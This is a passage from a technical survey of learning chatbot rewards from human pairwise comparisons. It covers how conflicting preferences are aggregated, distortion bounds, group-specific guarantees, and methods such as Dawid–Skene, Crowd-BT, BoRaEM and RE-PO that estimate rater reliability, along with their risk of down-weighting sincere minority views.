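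The researchers also measured the share of the variation in reward that the text of the answers explained. For the model with an average and a spread, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The drop suggests that the model detected the conflict. But a developer with a single data set would find the figure hard to interpret, because the model with ten levels also scored 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone.

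The experiment mixed two instructions, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels, so its results are weak evidence about groups of people with different values. The method also treats a rater's own inconsistency as another kind of hidden context, so in the example with X and Y, a wide spread could come from either the hesitant raters of population 1 or the divided raters of population 2.

### How much average benefit pooling can lose

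*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad the chosen answer can be when comparisons fail to identify the one that is best on average. It uses a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the average benefit of the best possible choice divided by the average benefit of the method's choice, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average benefit, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the benefit they could have had.

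The analysis makes several assumptions:

- Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and these values are comparable between people.
- Each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards but the same β, the number that says how closely labels follow rewards.
- The raters are a random sample of the users.
- The developer has unlimited labels for a single request.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one label per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

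(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They suggest a value for β by supposing that a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. That gives β = log(99) ≈ 4.6 and a limit of 2.34.

An example close to the worst case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority about 39% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. The other answers also tie with each other. The special answer has an average value of 0.19 and the others about 0.08, but the developer cannot identify it because every pair is tied.

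The limit is the same for every method, but some methods do worse than others:

| Method | Distortion for any β | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one label per rater | The formula above | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | The same | 2.34 |
| Reward model, no limit on how far training can change the chatbot | More than the formula, at most its square | Between 2.34 and 5.5 |
| Reward model, chatbot kept close to its starting point | Can grow exponentially with β | No upper limit given |

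At β = 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average benefit, while the known guarantee for a standard reward model is about 18%.

Nash learning uses no rewards and instead looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, as if two players were each trying to propose the answer that raters prefer. In the example with K, L and M, it would always choose K, which beats both alternatives. But it doesn't always find the best average. Medium summaries also beat both alternatives, so Nash learning would choose them, as the reward model does.

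The last row of the table matters most in practice, because developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from the model they started with. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which almost every comparison involves one popular answer that the penalty rules out, leaving two others. Their rewards mostly reflect how each did against the popular answer, so one that a tiny minority loves can get a higher reward than one that is worth far more on average. If the developer also chooses which answers to pair, instead of drawing each independently, the distortion of a standard reward model has no limit.

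These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires the answers in the comparisons to differ greatly from those the chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard method can be when the compared answers match the chatbot's usual ones. Their result for reward models also applies to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

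The guarantees depend on people choosing less consistently when they care less. In population 2, suppose the majority values X at 0.2, the minority values Y at 1, and each group values the other answer at 0. If everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4.6, the majority would pick X only 71% of the time, while the minority would pick Y 99% of the time. X would then get 43% of the labels, and the pooled reward would correctly favour Y. If people always pick their favourite, X gets 60% of the labels, although its average benefit is 0.12, against 0.40 for Y. Y's average benefit is 3.3 times X's, which exceeds the limit of 2.34 that Nash learning guarantees under its assumptions.

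### Repeated comparisons and rankings of three

The limit of 2.34 applies when each rater gives one label. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many labels per rater would remove this limit. In its model, each person in a sample compares the outputs of two chatbots on one task several times, and the goal is to rank the chatbots by average benefit.

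The obvious method is to estimate each person's strength of preference from their own labels and then average the estimates. This average is biased, and adding more raters doesn't remove the bias. For example, if a person's true strength of preference is 1, the largest possible value, chance can push the estimate down but not up. To rank two chatbots whose averages differ by Δ, this method needs repeated labels from each person, and the number needed grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ². Halving Δ therefore requires at least four times as many.

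Aiyer and Shao correct the bias by changing how wins turn into scores. Someone who picks the first chatbot in all three comparisons scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/β ≈ 1.83/β, and someone who picks it in only two scores (1 + 1/2 − 1)/β = 0.5/β. The average of these scores quickly approaches the true average difference as the number of repeats grows. The number of repeats needed is proportional to log(1/Δ), so halving the difference Δ adds only a fixed number. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better. A randomised version needs only a constant number of labels per person on average, though some people still have to give many.

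Aiyer and Shao's method requires repeated answers from each person, which existing data sets rarely contain. They note that one release from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread over different questions. The method also requires a known β and independent answers, but people remember what they said. Nor can it measure how strong preferences are if people always give the same answer. In population 2, with three repeats, everyone would score either 1.83 or −1.83, and the average would favour X by 0.37 (before dividing by β), however much the minority cared.

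Rankings of three options are another way to get more information from each rater. A proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues contains a simple example:

| | Half of the raters | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 3 | L, K, M | M, K, L |
| Population 4 | K, L, M | M, L, K |

Each cell lists the options from best to worst. In both populations, every pair of options splits the raters evenly, so the populations look the same if each comparison comes from a different rater. One full ranking from each rater distinguishes them, because everyone in population 3 puts K second and everyone in population 4 puts L second, which makes those options the natural compromises.

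The developer benefits from this only if each ranking is kept whole. Splitting each one into three separate comparisons and pooling them all loses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues' limit still applies to standard reward models and to Nash learning even when each rater gives several labels, because neither method uses the fact that the labels came from the same person.

When the developer knows which rater gave each label, some raters' answers can also help to estimate the answers that others didn't give. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) assumes that people's scores depend on a few features of the items, which each person may value differently. Its method can then estimate both individual and average scores, with margins of error, from a small fraction of the possible comparisons per person.

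### Serving groups separately

So far we have assumed that everyone receives answers from the same chatbot. A service that knows something about its users can answer them differently, which can sometimes remove the conflict. For example, if half of the users get a benefit of 1 from one answer only, and the other half get the same benefit from a different answer only, the average benefit is at most 0.5 under any single policy, but 1 if each half receives the answer it prefers.

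Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, so a user might be a student, a programmer and a French speaker at once. Ten groups could produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate chatbot for each, so their algorithm learns one policy that depends on a user's groups. It uses one label per rater and gives every group the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The number of labels required grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so it is about ten times higher when that share is 1% than when it is 10%.

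At β = 4.6, a guarantee of 2.34 for each group is still loose. It becomes much tighter if a group's members want nearly the same thing, and approaches 1 if almost all of them share a favourite that the chatbot is free to give. Brodkey and colleagues also tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. Four coffees are a much easier problem than open-ended text, and the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model that the theory assumes.

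### Four ways to combine conflicting preferences

A developer who knows that raters want different things has at least four options. They lead to different outcomes in population 2, where the minority cares five times as much:

| Response | Outcome in population 2 | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged reward | Everyone gets Y | Each person's strength of preference, on a common scale |
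| A reward for each group | The majority gets X and the minority gets Y | Each user's group, during training and use |
| Protection of the worst-off group | Depends on how "worst-off" is defined | Groups, strengths and a starting level for each group |
| A set of rewards calibrated to the split | Six rewards in ten favour X | A rule for turning the set into a decision |

**One averaged reward** counts everyone equally and takes account of how much they care. Shirali and colleagues also argue for it mathematically. We can't learn the absolute level of anyone's reward from comparisons, so a sensible rule should give the same result if we add a constant to all of one group's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that do this among those that combine the groups' rewards separately for each answer.

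Averaging still requires a common scale, which comparisons don't provide, so careful raters will count as if they cared more. The data must also record which labels came from the same rater. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with one other label from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. They conclude that a developer who wants to get the average exactly right without wasting data must first train separate reward models for different kinds of people.

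**Using a separate reward for each group** avoids unnecessary compromise. It suits preferences about length and format, since one user can get a short answer while another gets a long one. The approach fails when the groups are unknown or their members disagree. It is also unsuitable where everyone should get the same answer. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as areas where a shared standard may matter more than individual preferences.

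**Protecting the worst-off group** means maximising the reward of the group that does worst. Gölz and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues, who propose this rule and argue that standard training may follow the majority and ignore a minority. The rule fails Shirali and colleagues' test, because adding the same number to both of a group's rewards can change which option the rule picks without changing any labels. Suppose group 1 gets 1 point from X and 0 from Y, while group 2 gets 0 from X and 5 from Y. The worst-off group gets 0 either way. If we add 10 points to both of group 2's rewards, the rule picks X, because group 1 is now worst off and prefers X. If we add them to group 1's rewards instead, the rule picks Y, because group 2 is now worst off and prefers Y.

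The developer can avoid the problem by measuring how much each group loses compared with its own favourite. Group 2 loses five points under X and group 1 loses one under Y, so Y has the smaller maximum loss whatever constants we add. But the result depends on which other answers are available, since a new answer that group 1 strongly preferred would increase its loss under both X and Y. A very small group with strong preferences could also decide the outcome for everyone.

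**A calibrated set of rewards** preserves the disagreement among raters. If they split 60–40 between X and Y, the developer would keep ten reward functions, six ranking X higher and four ranking Y higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributions are a version of this idea, but they draw each answer's reward separately, so they don't record which opinions go together. The developer can use the set to tell when an answer is controversial or when the chatbot should ask users what they want.

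However, the chatbot has to give an answer. If it picks one of the ten rewards at random each time, it will give Y to 40% of users in population 1, where everyone prefers X. The ten rewards match the split in the labels but do not show what caused it, so the developer still needs repeated comparisons to find out.

### Three roles for raters

The choice between these responses depends partly on why anyone should follow the raters' judgements. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. As an extension of the designers, they try to answer as the designers would if they had the time. As a source of evidence, they help to establish a fact or what the public thinks. As an authority, they are entitled to a say in how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

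| Role | Suitable raters | Meaning of a 60–40 split | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters misread the designers | Majority, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are wrong | Majority |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Opinion is divided | Keep the percentages |
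| Authority | A random or representative sample | People want different things | A fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha suit the first two rows. In the other two, low agreement may accurately reflect real disagreement in the population, and removing the raters who disagree would make the data worse.

The wording of the question can also push raters towards one role. In Coyne's examples, asking "Which best fits company policy?" treats raters as an extension of the developer, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites them to exercise authority. A developer who asks the first question cannot later present the labels as the public's view.

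The authority role is the hardest to justify. It gives raters authority over the designers, though raters are usually paid workers who answer to those designers. Coyne replies that organisations can create roles with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. He accepts that a single rater has no such authority, and requires that the group of raters be representative and that the designers agree to be bound by it. Few preference data sets are likely to meet these conditions. Even when one does, the role does not determine which rule to use when raters disagree. Coyne starts from majority rule, partly because people who lose one vote can win others, but a minority that loses on every question has less reason to accept it.

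Which of the four responses fits best depends on the raters' role. Designers who use raters as an extension of their own judgement have little need to average ratings or protect the worst-off, since they can decide disputed cases themselves. If the labels are evidence about public opinion, a calibrated set represents that evidence most faithfully, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it. Averaging, separate rewards and protection of the worst-off all depend on a view of what people are owed, so they need a moral argument as well as data. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a role for each. For a chatbot, experts might judge accuracy, trained staff the company's style, and a representative sample how to handle contested values.

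In the running example, F matches R2, G matches R3, and voting leaves the two candidates tied. If the raters stand in for the developer, the developer can break the tie by judging pairs 7 to 10 personally. If the raters are evidence about what users want, three people are far too few, and the developer should show those four pairs to a larger sample and ask some of them twice. If R2 and R3 represent two lasting groups of users, the developer could train one version of the chatbot on F and another on G instead of choosing between them.

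## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Raters who want the same thing from a chatbot can still differ in skill and care, so a developer may want to give some raters' labels more weight. Majority voting counts every label equally. Preference data rarely come with correct answers to score raters against, so statisticians estimate the answers and the raters' quality together. They guess the answers, score each rater against those guesses, give higher-scoring raters more weight in the next round of guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

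### Scoring raters without an answer key

The method goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, which contain errors of measurement even though nobody knows the patient's true answer. For comparisons with two possible labels, a simple version of their algorithm works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice as the provisional right answer to each comparison.
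2. Count how often each rater departs from the provisional answers. This gives an error rate for each person.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is right, so that a rater with a 5% error rate has more influence than one with a 40% error rate.
4. Return to step 2, counting uncertain answers as fractions, and continue until the error rates settle.

This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM). Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

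In the running example, R1 never disagrees with the majority, while R2 and R3 each do so twice, so their error rates are 0%, 20% and 20%. With an error rate of zero, R1 is treated as always right, so the algorithm adopts R1's answers to all ten comparisons and stops. The data do not justify this confidence in R1. If three equally good raters split two to one on four comparisons, and chance decides who is outvoted each time, there is a 56% probability that at least one of them is never outvoted. R1's answers are also the same as the majority's, so F and G remain tied.

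The method does better with more labels. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) estimated raters' ability on six data sets for which experts had supplied the right answers, once using those answers and once without them. The two sets of estimates were highly correlated on most of the data sets. Recovering the estimates without the answers became harder as the model included more parameters for each rater and item. Because the items had known right answers, the result supports using the method when raters disagree because some are mistaken, but not when they differ in taste.

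### Two formulas for comparisons

Dawid and Skene's error rates don't account for how hard each comparison is. Suppose two equally careful raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but one judges pairs whose rewards differ by 1 and the other judges pairs whose rewards differ by 3. Their error rates would be 27% and 5%. The model needs to include the rewards to avoid penalising the first rater for judging harder pairs.

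Crowd-BT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, does this by mixing right and reversed answers. With probability q the rater answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and otherwise the rater gives the opposite answer:

P(A preferred to B) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

Here d is the difference in reward and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with q = 1 follows the shared reward, one with q = ½ answers at random, and one with q = 0 has the opposite preferences.

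The other formula multiplies the reward difference by a rater weight β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × d)

This is the β used earlier to describe how closely labels follow the reward, but with a separate value for each rater. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this form and allowed β to be negative for raters who consistently choose the worse item.

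For close pairs the two formulas are almost the same. A rater with q = 0.8 and a rater with β = 0.6 are hard to tell apart when d is 1, but their predicted labels diverge as the difference grows:

| Difference in reward, d | Crowd-BT with q = 0.8 | Scaled form with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% pick the better answer | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 80% | 99.8% |

Under Crowd-BT, one label in five is wrong however obvious the answer is, which suits a rater who sometimes clicks without reading. The scaled form suits a rater who reads everything but has trouble seeing small differences. Under the scaled form, a wrong answer on an easy pair with d = 10 has a probability of about 0.25%, so a single careless click can sharply lower the β estimated for an otherwise good rater. Pairs with an obvious answer would therefore help a developer choose between the formulas.

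In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) assume that a rater makes an informed choice with some probability and otherwise tosses a coin. Their formula is equivalent to Crowd-BT, except that it doesn't allow for raters who are worse than chance. For example, a rater who guesses 40% of the time gives the wrong answer in half of those cases, which is the same as q = 0.8. Aczel et al. report more robust rankings than a Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells ranking and rater evaluation based on such models.

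### How BoRaEM works

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an EM algorithm for the scaled form, called BoRaEM. The S-shaped logistic curve makes the best rewards and weights hard to calculate directly. BoRaEM replaces the curve, one round at a time, with a parabola for each label, and the best point on a parabola has a simple formula. Each round has these steps:

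1. For every label, multiply the rater's current weight by the current reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Call the result u.
2. Calculate κ = tanh(u/2) / (2u), which sets how sharply that label's parabola bends. When u is 0, κ is ¼. When u is 3, κ is about 0.15.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and update each rater's weight.
4. Hold the weights fixed and update the rewards by solving a set of linear equations. Shift them so that they average zero.
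5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they settle, rescale the rewards to a standard spread, adjust the weights to match, and begin the next round.

The formula in step 3 is

β = Σ d / (2 × Σ κd²)

where the sums run over all of one rater's labels, and d is positive if the rater chose the item with the higher current reward and negative otherwise.

We can work through one update on the running example with every reward gap set to 1 in the majority's direction and κ set to ¼. R1 agrees with the majority ten times, so the top of the fraction is 10 and the bottom is 2 × ¼ × 10 = 5, which gives a weight of 2. R2 agrees eight times and disagrees twice, so the top is 8 − 2 = 6 and the weight is 6/5 = 1.2. R3 also gets 1.2. Only the ratios of the weights matter, and these are 1 : 0.6 : 0.6.

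The next step is to update the rewards. If no answer appears in more than one pair, the new gap for a pair is the weight on one side minus the weight on the other, divided by 2κ times the sum of the squared weights. This gives 1.28 for the six unanimous pairs and 0.58 for the four split ones. The split pairs now look closer, so disagreeing on them lowers the weights of R2 and R3 by less, and the next update gives weights of 1 : 0.77 : 0.77. Repeating the updates with κ still at ¼ converges to about 1 : 0.8 : 0.8. On the same labels, Dawid and Skene's method let R1's judgements decide the result, whereas the scaled form attributes part of the disagreement to close pairs.

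The weights don't help to choose between F and G, because F agrees with R2, G agrees with R3, and those two raters have equal weights.

### Tests with real and simulated raters

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real data sets. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two people in photographs was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly, according to the people's real ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

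| Method | Weights raters? | Ages | Reading difficulty | Running time, ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | Yes | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Scaled form, from Jin and colleagues | Yes | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| BoRaEM | Yes | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

On the age data, weighting raters improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the data collectors had already removed workers who failed check questions with large age gaps. On the passage data, weighting improved accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points, and Crowd-BT was the most accurate method. Neither formula for rater error is clearly better on this evidence, but BoRaEM is much faster than the other two methods that use weights.

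Larger differences appeared when the researchers added bad raters to the age data. These raters chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or reversed the right answer, and one test combined all three types. They made up at most 44.4% of the total, so the original workers were always in the majority. BoRaEM and the other versions of the scaled form held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate.

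Estimating weights also requires enough labels from each person. In a simulation, Shejole and colleagues divided 25,000 comparisons among as few as 500 raters (fifty labels each) and as many as 8,000 (about three each). Every method got worse as the number of raters rose, and Crowd-BT declined more than BoRaEM. By a rough calculation, ten labels from a rater who agrees with the majority 80% of the time give a weight of 0.6, plus or minus about 0.5. Reducing that margin to 0.1 takes around 250 labels.

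When raters' weights differ and the model is right, estimating each rater's weight from many labels gives more precise item scores than assuming that everyone is equally reliable. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*. Their proof assumes that all raters are judging the same underlying score.

### What the labels cannot determine

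Doubling all the rewards and halving all the weights doesn't change any predictions, just as when all raters share a single β. BoRaEM's rescaling step picks one of these equivalent solutions, and the choice is usually harmless.

Reversing the sign of every rater's weight and every reward also leaves the predictions the same. In the running example, giving R1 a weight of 1 and the majority's answers a higher reward fits the labels exactly as well as giving R1 a weight of −1, changing the signs of R2's and R3's weights, and giving the answers the majority rejected a higher reward. Under the second solution, all three raters can tell which answer is better but always choose the worse one. A chatbot trained on that reward would learn to give the answers people rejected, and collecting more labels cannot rule out this solution. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, with q replaced by 1 − q for every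 rater.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that unlimited labels can determine everything else, up to a constant added to all the rewards, if two conditions hold. First, the comparisons must link all the behaviours, directly or through other behaviours. Second, the raters must be linked by judging some of the same pairs, and the two items in those pairs must differ in reward. Without the second condition, the labels may not determine even the raters' relative weights. If R2 judged only programs and R3 judged only poems, we could double the reward differences between programs and halve R2's weight, and both raters' labels would fit just as well as before.

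Forbidding negative weights, as Xie and colleagues do, is an easy way to remove the sign ambiguity. But the model must then treat a truly reversed rater as a random one, which loses the information in that person's labels. Methods that allow negative weights keep the information but need some other way to choose the direction. In one set of Shejole and colleagues' simulations, the weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about half of the raters were reversed. The labels could not show which half, so something else, such as the starting values, must have determined the direction.

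### Why reliable raters must outnumber reversed ones

Hosseini and colleagues studied this choice of direction with TriTrust-PBRL, which learns a neural reward model and each rater's signed weight at the same time. It starts with equal weights and a reward of zero for every behaviour, so the first update is close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and moves the reward in the direction that most of the informative raters favour. Once the reward ranks some behaviours, the weights rise for raters who agree with it, drift towards zero for those who answer at random, and turn negative for those who consistently disagree.

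The researchers first tested this on simulated data with four raters, who each labelled 256 pairs that no other rater saw. Reliable raters followed the true reward, noisy ones guessed, and reversed ones followed the opposite of the true reward. They ran each mixture of raters 200 times and counted a run as successful if the correlation between the learned and the true reward was above 0.5.

| Raters | Success, rewards start at zero | Success, rewards start large and random |
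|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable raters and one whose preferences were reversed, the average learned weights were about 0.84 and −0.84 respectively. With three reversed raters and one reliable one, the same method learned the opposite reward every time and treated the reliable rater as the reversed one. When most raters were reliable, the method did badly if it started from large random rewards, because the first weights depended on which raters happened to agree with a random ranking.

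A second experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, reversed and noisy raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and failed when there were more reversed raters. Noisy raters made little difference except near a tie. The "reliable majority" condition therefore requires only that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones, so a group with three reliable raters, two reversed ones and five who guess would satisfy it.

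The method then trained simulated robots on four control tasks. In the first three, one of the four raters gave either reversed or noisy labels. PEBBLE is an existing method that gives all raters equal weight, while RIME and MCP try to limit the damage from individual bad labels.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Sweeping an object into a hole | With a reversed rater, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME about half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP hardly ever. |
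| Opening a door | With a reversed rater, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. |
| Making a cheetah-like robot run | With a reversed rater, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative about 570. |
| Making a two-legged robot walk | With 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two noisy ones and one reversed one produced a score of 533. Replacing the reversed rater with a third noisy one lowered it to 263. |

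The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of reversing. The walking result makes sense because a rater who always picks the wrong one of two options still reveals the right one. A rater who reverses answers only some of the time, at random, is less useful. When a simulated rater reversed only some of the answers, the learned weight ended up near zero or slightly positive.

In a separate walking test, the researchers kept the same kind of neural reward model but replaced the weights with Crowd-BT's mixture of right and reversed answers. This version learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for the full method. But all the raters in these experiments were programs that followed the scaled form, which favoured the method, and RIME and MCP were not designed for reversed raters, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show that the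 algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about how often real people behave like the reversed programs.

### Versions for language models

Two recent methods build rater reliability into the training of chatbots, and both can modify direct preference optimisation.

RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, treats each label as possibly wrong and estimates the probability w that it is right. It combines the rater's estimated reliability q with the probability p that the current model gives to the rater's choice:

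w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For a rater with q = 0.8, w is 0.8 if the model scores the two answers equally (p = 0.5). It rises to 0.97 if the model scores the rater's choice much higher (p = 0.9), and falls to 0.31 if the model scores the other answer much higher (p = 0.1). In that last case, the method counts the label as 31% for the rater's choice and 69% for the other answer, so training pushes the chatbot towards the answer the rater rejected. The rater's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels. The formula comes from Crowd-BT, with a language model supplying the rewards, so it can be used even when no two raters judge the same comparison.

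Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to four training algorithms and two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. RE-PO generally improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, by up to 7.0 percentage points. They also prove that RE-PO recovers each rater's true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences perfectly, which is a demanding condition because the purpose of training is to learn those preferences.

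*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, a method that estimates raters' reliability before training the chatbot. RGPO first runs Dawid and Skene's algorithm on labels that can be A, B or a tie. This produces a table for each rater, showing how often they give each label for each estimated right answer. A rater who avoids committing would have high numbers in the "tie" column. The rater's reliability score is their rate of right labels, averaged over the three possible answers. RGPO then drops the comparisons it estimates to be ties and trains the chatbot on the rest.

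In training, comparisons on which reliable raters agree count for more. RGPO measures agreement as

s = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With five equally reliable raters, s is 1 for a 5–0 vote and only 0.03 for a 3–2 vote. The final weight is ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a setting chosen by the developer. Since tanh is never negative here, this weight cannot fall below ½ or rise above 1. A 3–2 vote therefore keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one, which is a milder correction than the values of s suggest. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO outperformed widely used training methods that ignore rater reliability.

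Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan published a related method, reliability-aware preference learning, in 2025. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates how reliable each judgement is and uses the estimates as weights when training a reward model.

### When a minority view looks like unreliability

All these methods score raters by how well they agree with a shared answer or reward. Someone with a different but consistent view of a good answer will score badly, however careful they are. In the first BoRaEM update above, a rater who departs from the majority on a share x of the comparisons gets a weight of 1 − 2x, relative to someone who never does:

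| Disagreement with the majority | Weight | Treatment of the rater's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | They count for less |
| 50% | 0 | They are ignored |
| 80% | −0.6 | They count as votes for the answers the rater rejected |

R2's weight of 0.6 would be the same whether R2 misread pairs 8 and 10 or sincerely preferred the other answers. A rater who disagrees on half of the comparisons for good reasons gets the same weight as someone who answers by tossing a coin.

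Negative weights do the most harm. Suppose ten people compare short answers with long ones, and six always choose the short answer while four always choose the long one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels will predict that 60% of labels favour short answers, which at least preserves the split. A model with signed weights can fit the labels much better by giving the four dissenters negative weights, but it then counts their labels as further evidence for short answers, as if all ten people had preferred them.

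The people in the minority may also be right. In the earlier example of a shared error, most raters preferred answers that looked better than they were. An expert who noticed the faults would disagree with the other raters, and the algorithm would then give that expert's labels less weight. This is more likely when the algorithm starts from the majority's answers. RE-PO adds a further risk because it uses a model that has learned the majority's taste to help identify which of the remaining labels are mistakes.

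The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. Xie and colleagues argue that when couriers disagree about how difficult delivery routes are, the disagreement reflects expertise rather than personal preference. That is plausible, and a low weight for an inexperienced courier seems fair. The argument is less plausible for chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in MultiPref to individual taste, and Cao and colleagues report clear gains from RE-PO on the same dataset. Some of the labels that RE-PO treats as noise there are probably sincere preferences. We could not tell from a higher win rate with a single automatic judge whether the people who gave those labels are now worse off.

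Huang and colleagues anticipate the criticism, writing that their estimated true preference only summarises conflicting labels and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But whatever the target is called, RGPO still trains the chatbot in one direction on each comparison and lowers the scores of raters who hold a minority view.

### Telling dissent from carelessness

**Answer-key questions** test raters on comparisons where one answer is plainly wrong, such as a sum with an error in it. If R2 gets these right but disagrees with R1 elsewhere, carelessness is less likely to explain the disagreement. The test needs a fair number of questions, because a rater who is wrong 20% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right and a 1% chance of getting twenty. Answer-key questions can also settle the sign ambiguity, because a reward function that scores the wrong sums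 higher must have the wrong sign.

However, Shejole and colleagues point out that questions with known answers are often unavailable and cost money to ask. Questions of taste have no correct answers, and if the developer supplies answers anyway, the test will measure agreement with the developer.

**Repeat checks** measure a rater's consistency without comparing them with other raters. A rater who makes independent mistakes 20% of the time will match their own earlier label on 68% of repeats, and has a 0.04% chance of matching on all 20 of 20 repeats. A rater with a settled minority view should match nearly every time, even if BoRaEM gives them a weight of zero. Repeat checks cannot distinguish such a view from a consistent misunderstanding of the instructions.

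**Grouping raters** lets the model learn a separate reward for each cluster of people who judge alike, and then weight raters by how well they agree with their own group. Hosseini and colleagues mention Crowd-PrefRL, a method that can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests every user labelled every comparison, and most data sets have far less overlap. If there are too many groups, a careless rater can also end up in a group of one, and so agree perfectly with their own group. The running example is too small for grouping to help. R1 sides with R2 on two of the split pairs and with R3 on the other two, so there is no reason to group R1 with either.

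**Weights that vary by topic** can account for a rater who judges code well but poetry badly. Hosseini and colleagues describe work by Czempin and colleagues (2025) in which each rater's weight depends on the situation and cannot be negative. If R2 disagreed with the majority only about length, R2's labels on accuracy could keep their full weight, but R2's opinion on length would still count for little. This approach also needs more labels. A reasonably precise weight takes about 250, so a rater with five topics would have to give about 1,250.

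Before using a negative weight, a developer can check why it is negative. Some people reverse their answers by accident, for instance by reading 1 as the best score on a scale from 1 to 5. If R3 had a strongly negative weight, the developer could show R3 a few of the original comparisons and ask which answer is better and why. Reversing the labels would recover good data if R3 had misread the scale, but it would record the opposite of what R3 wants if R3 stood by the original answers.

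## Learning from noisy comparisons without knowing the raters

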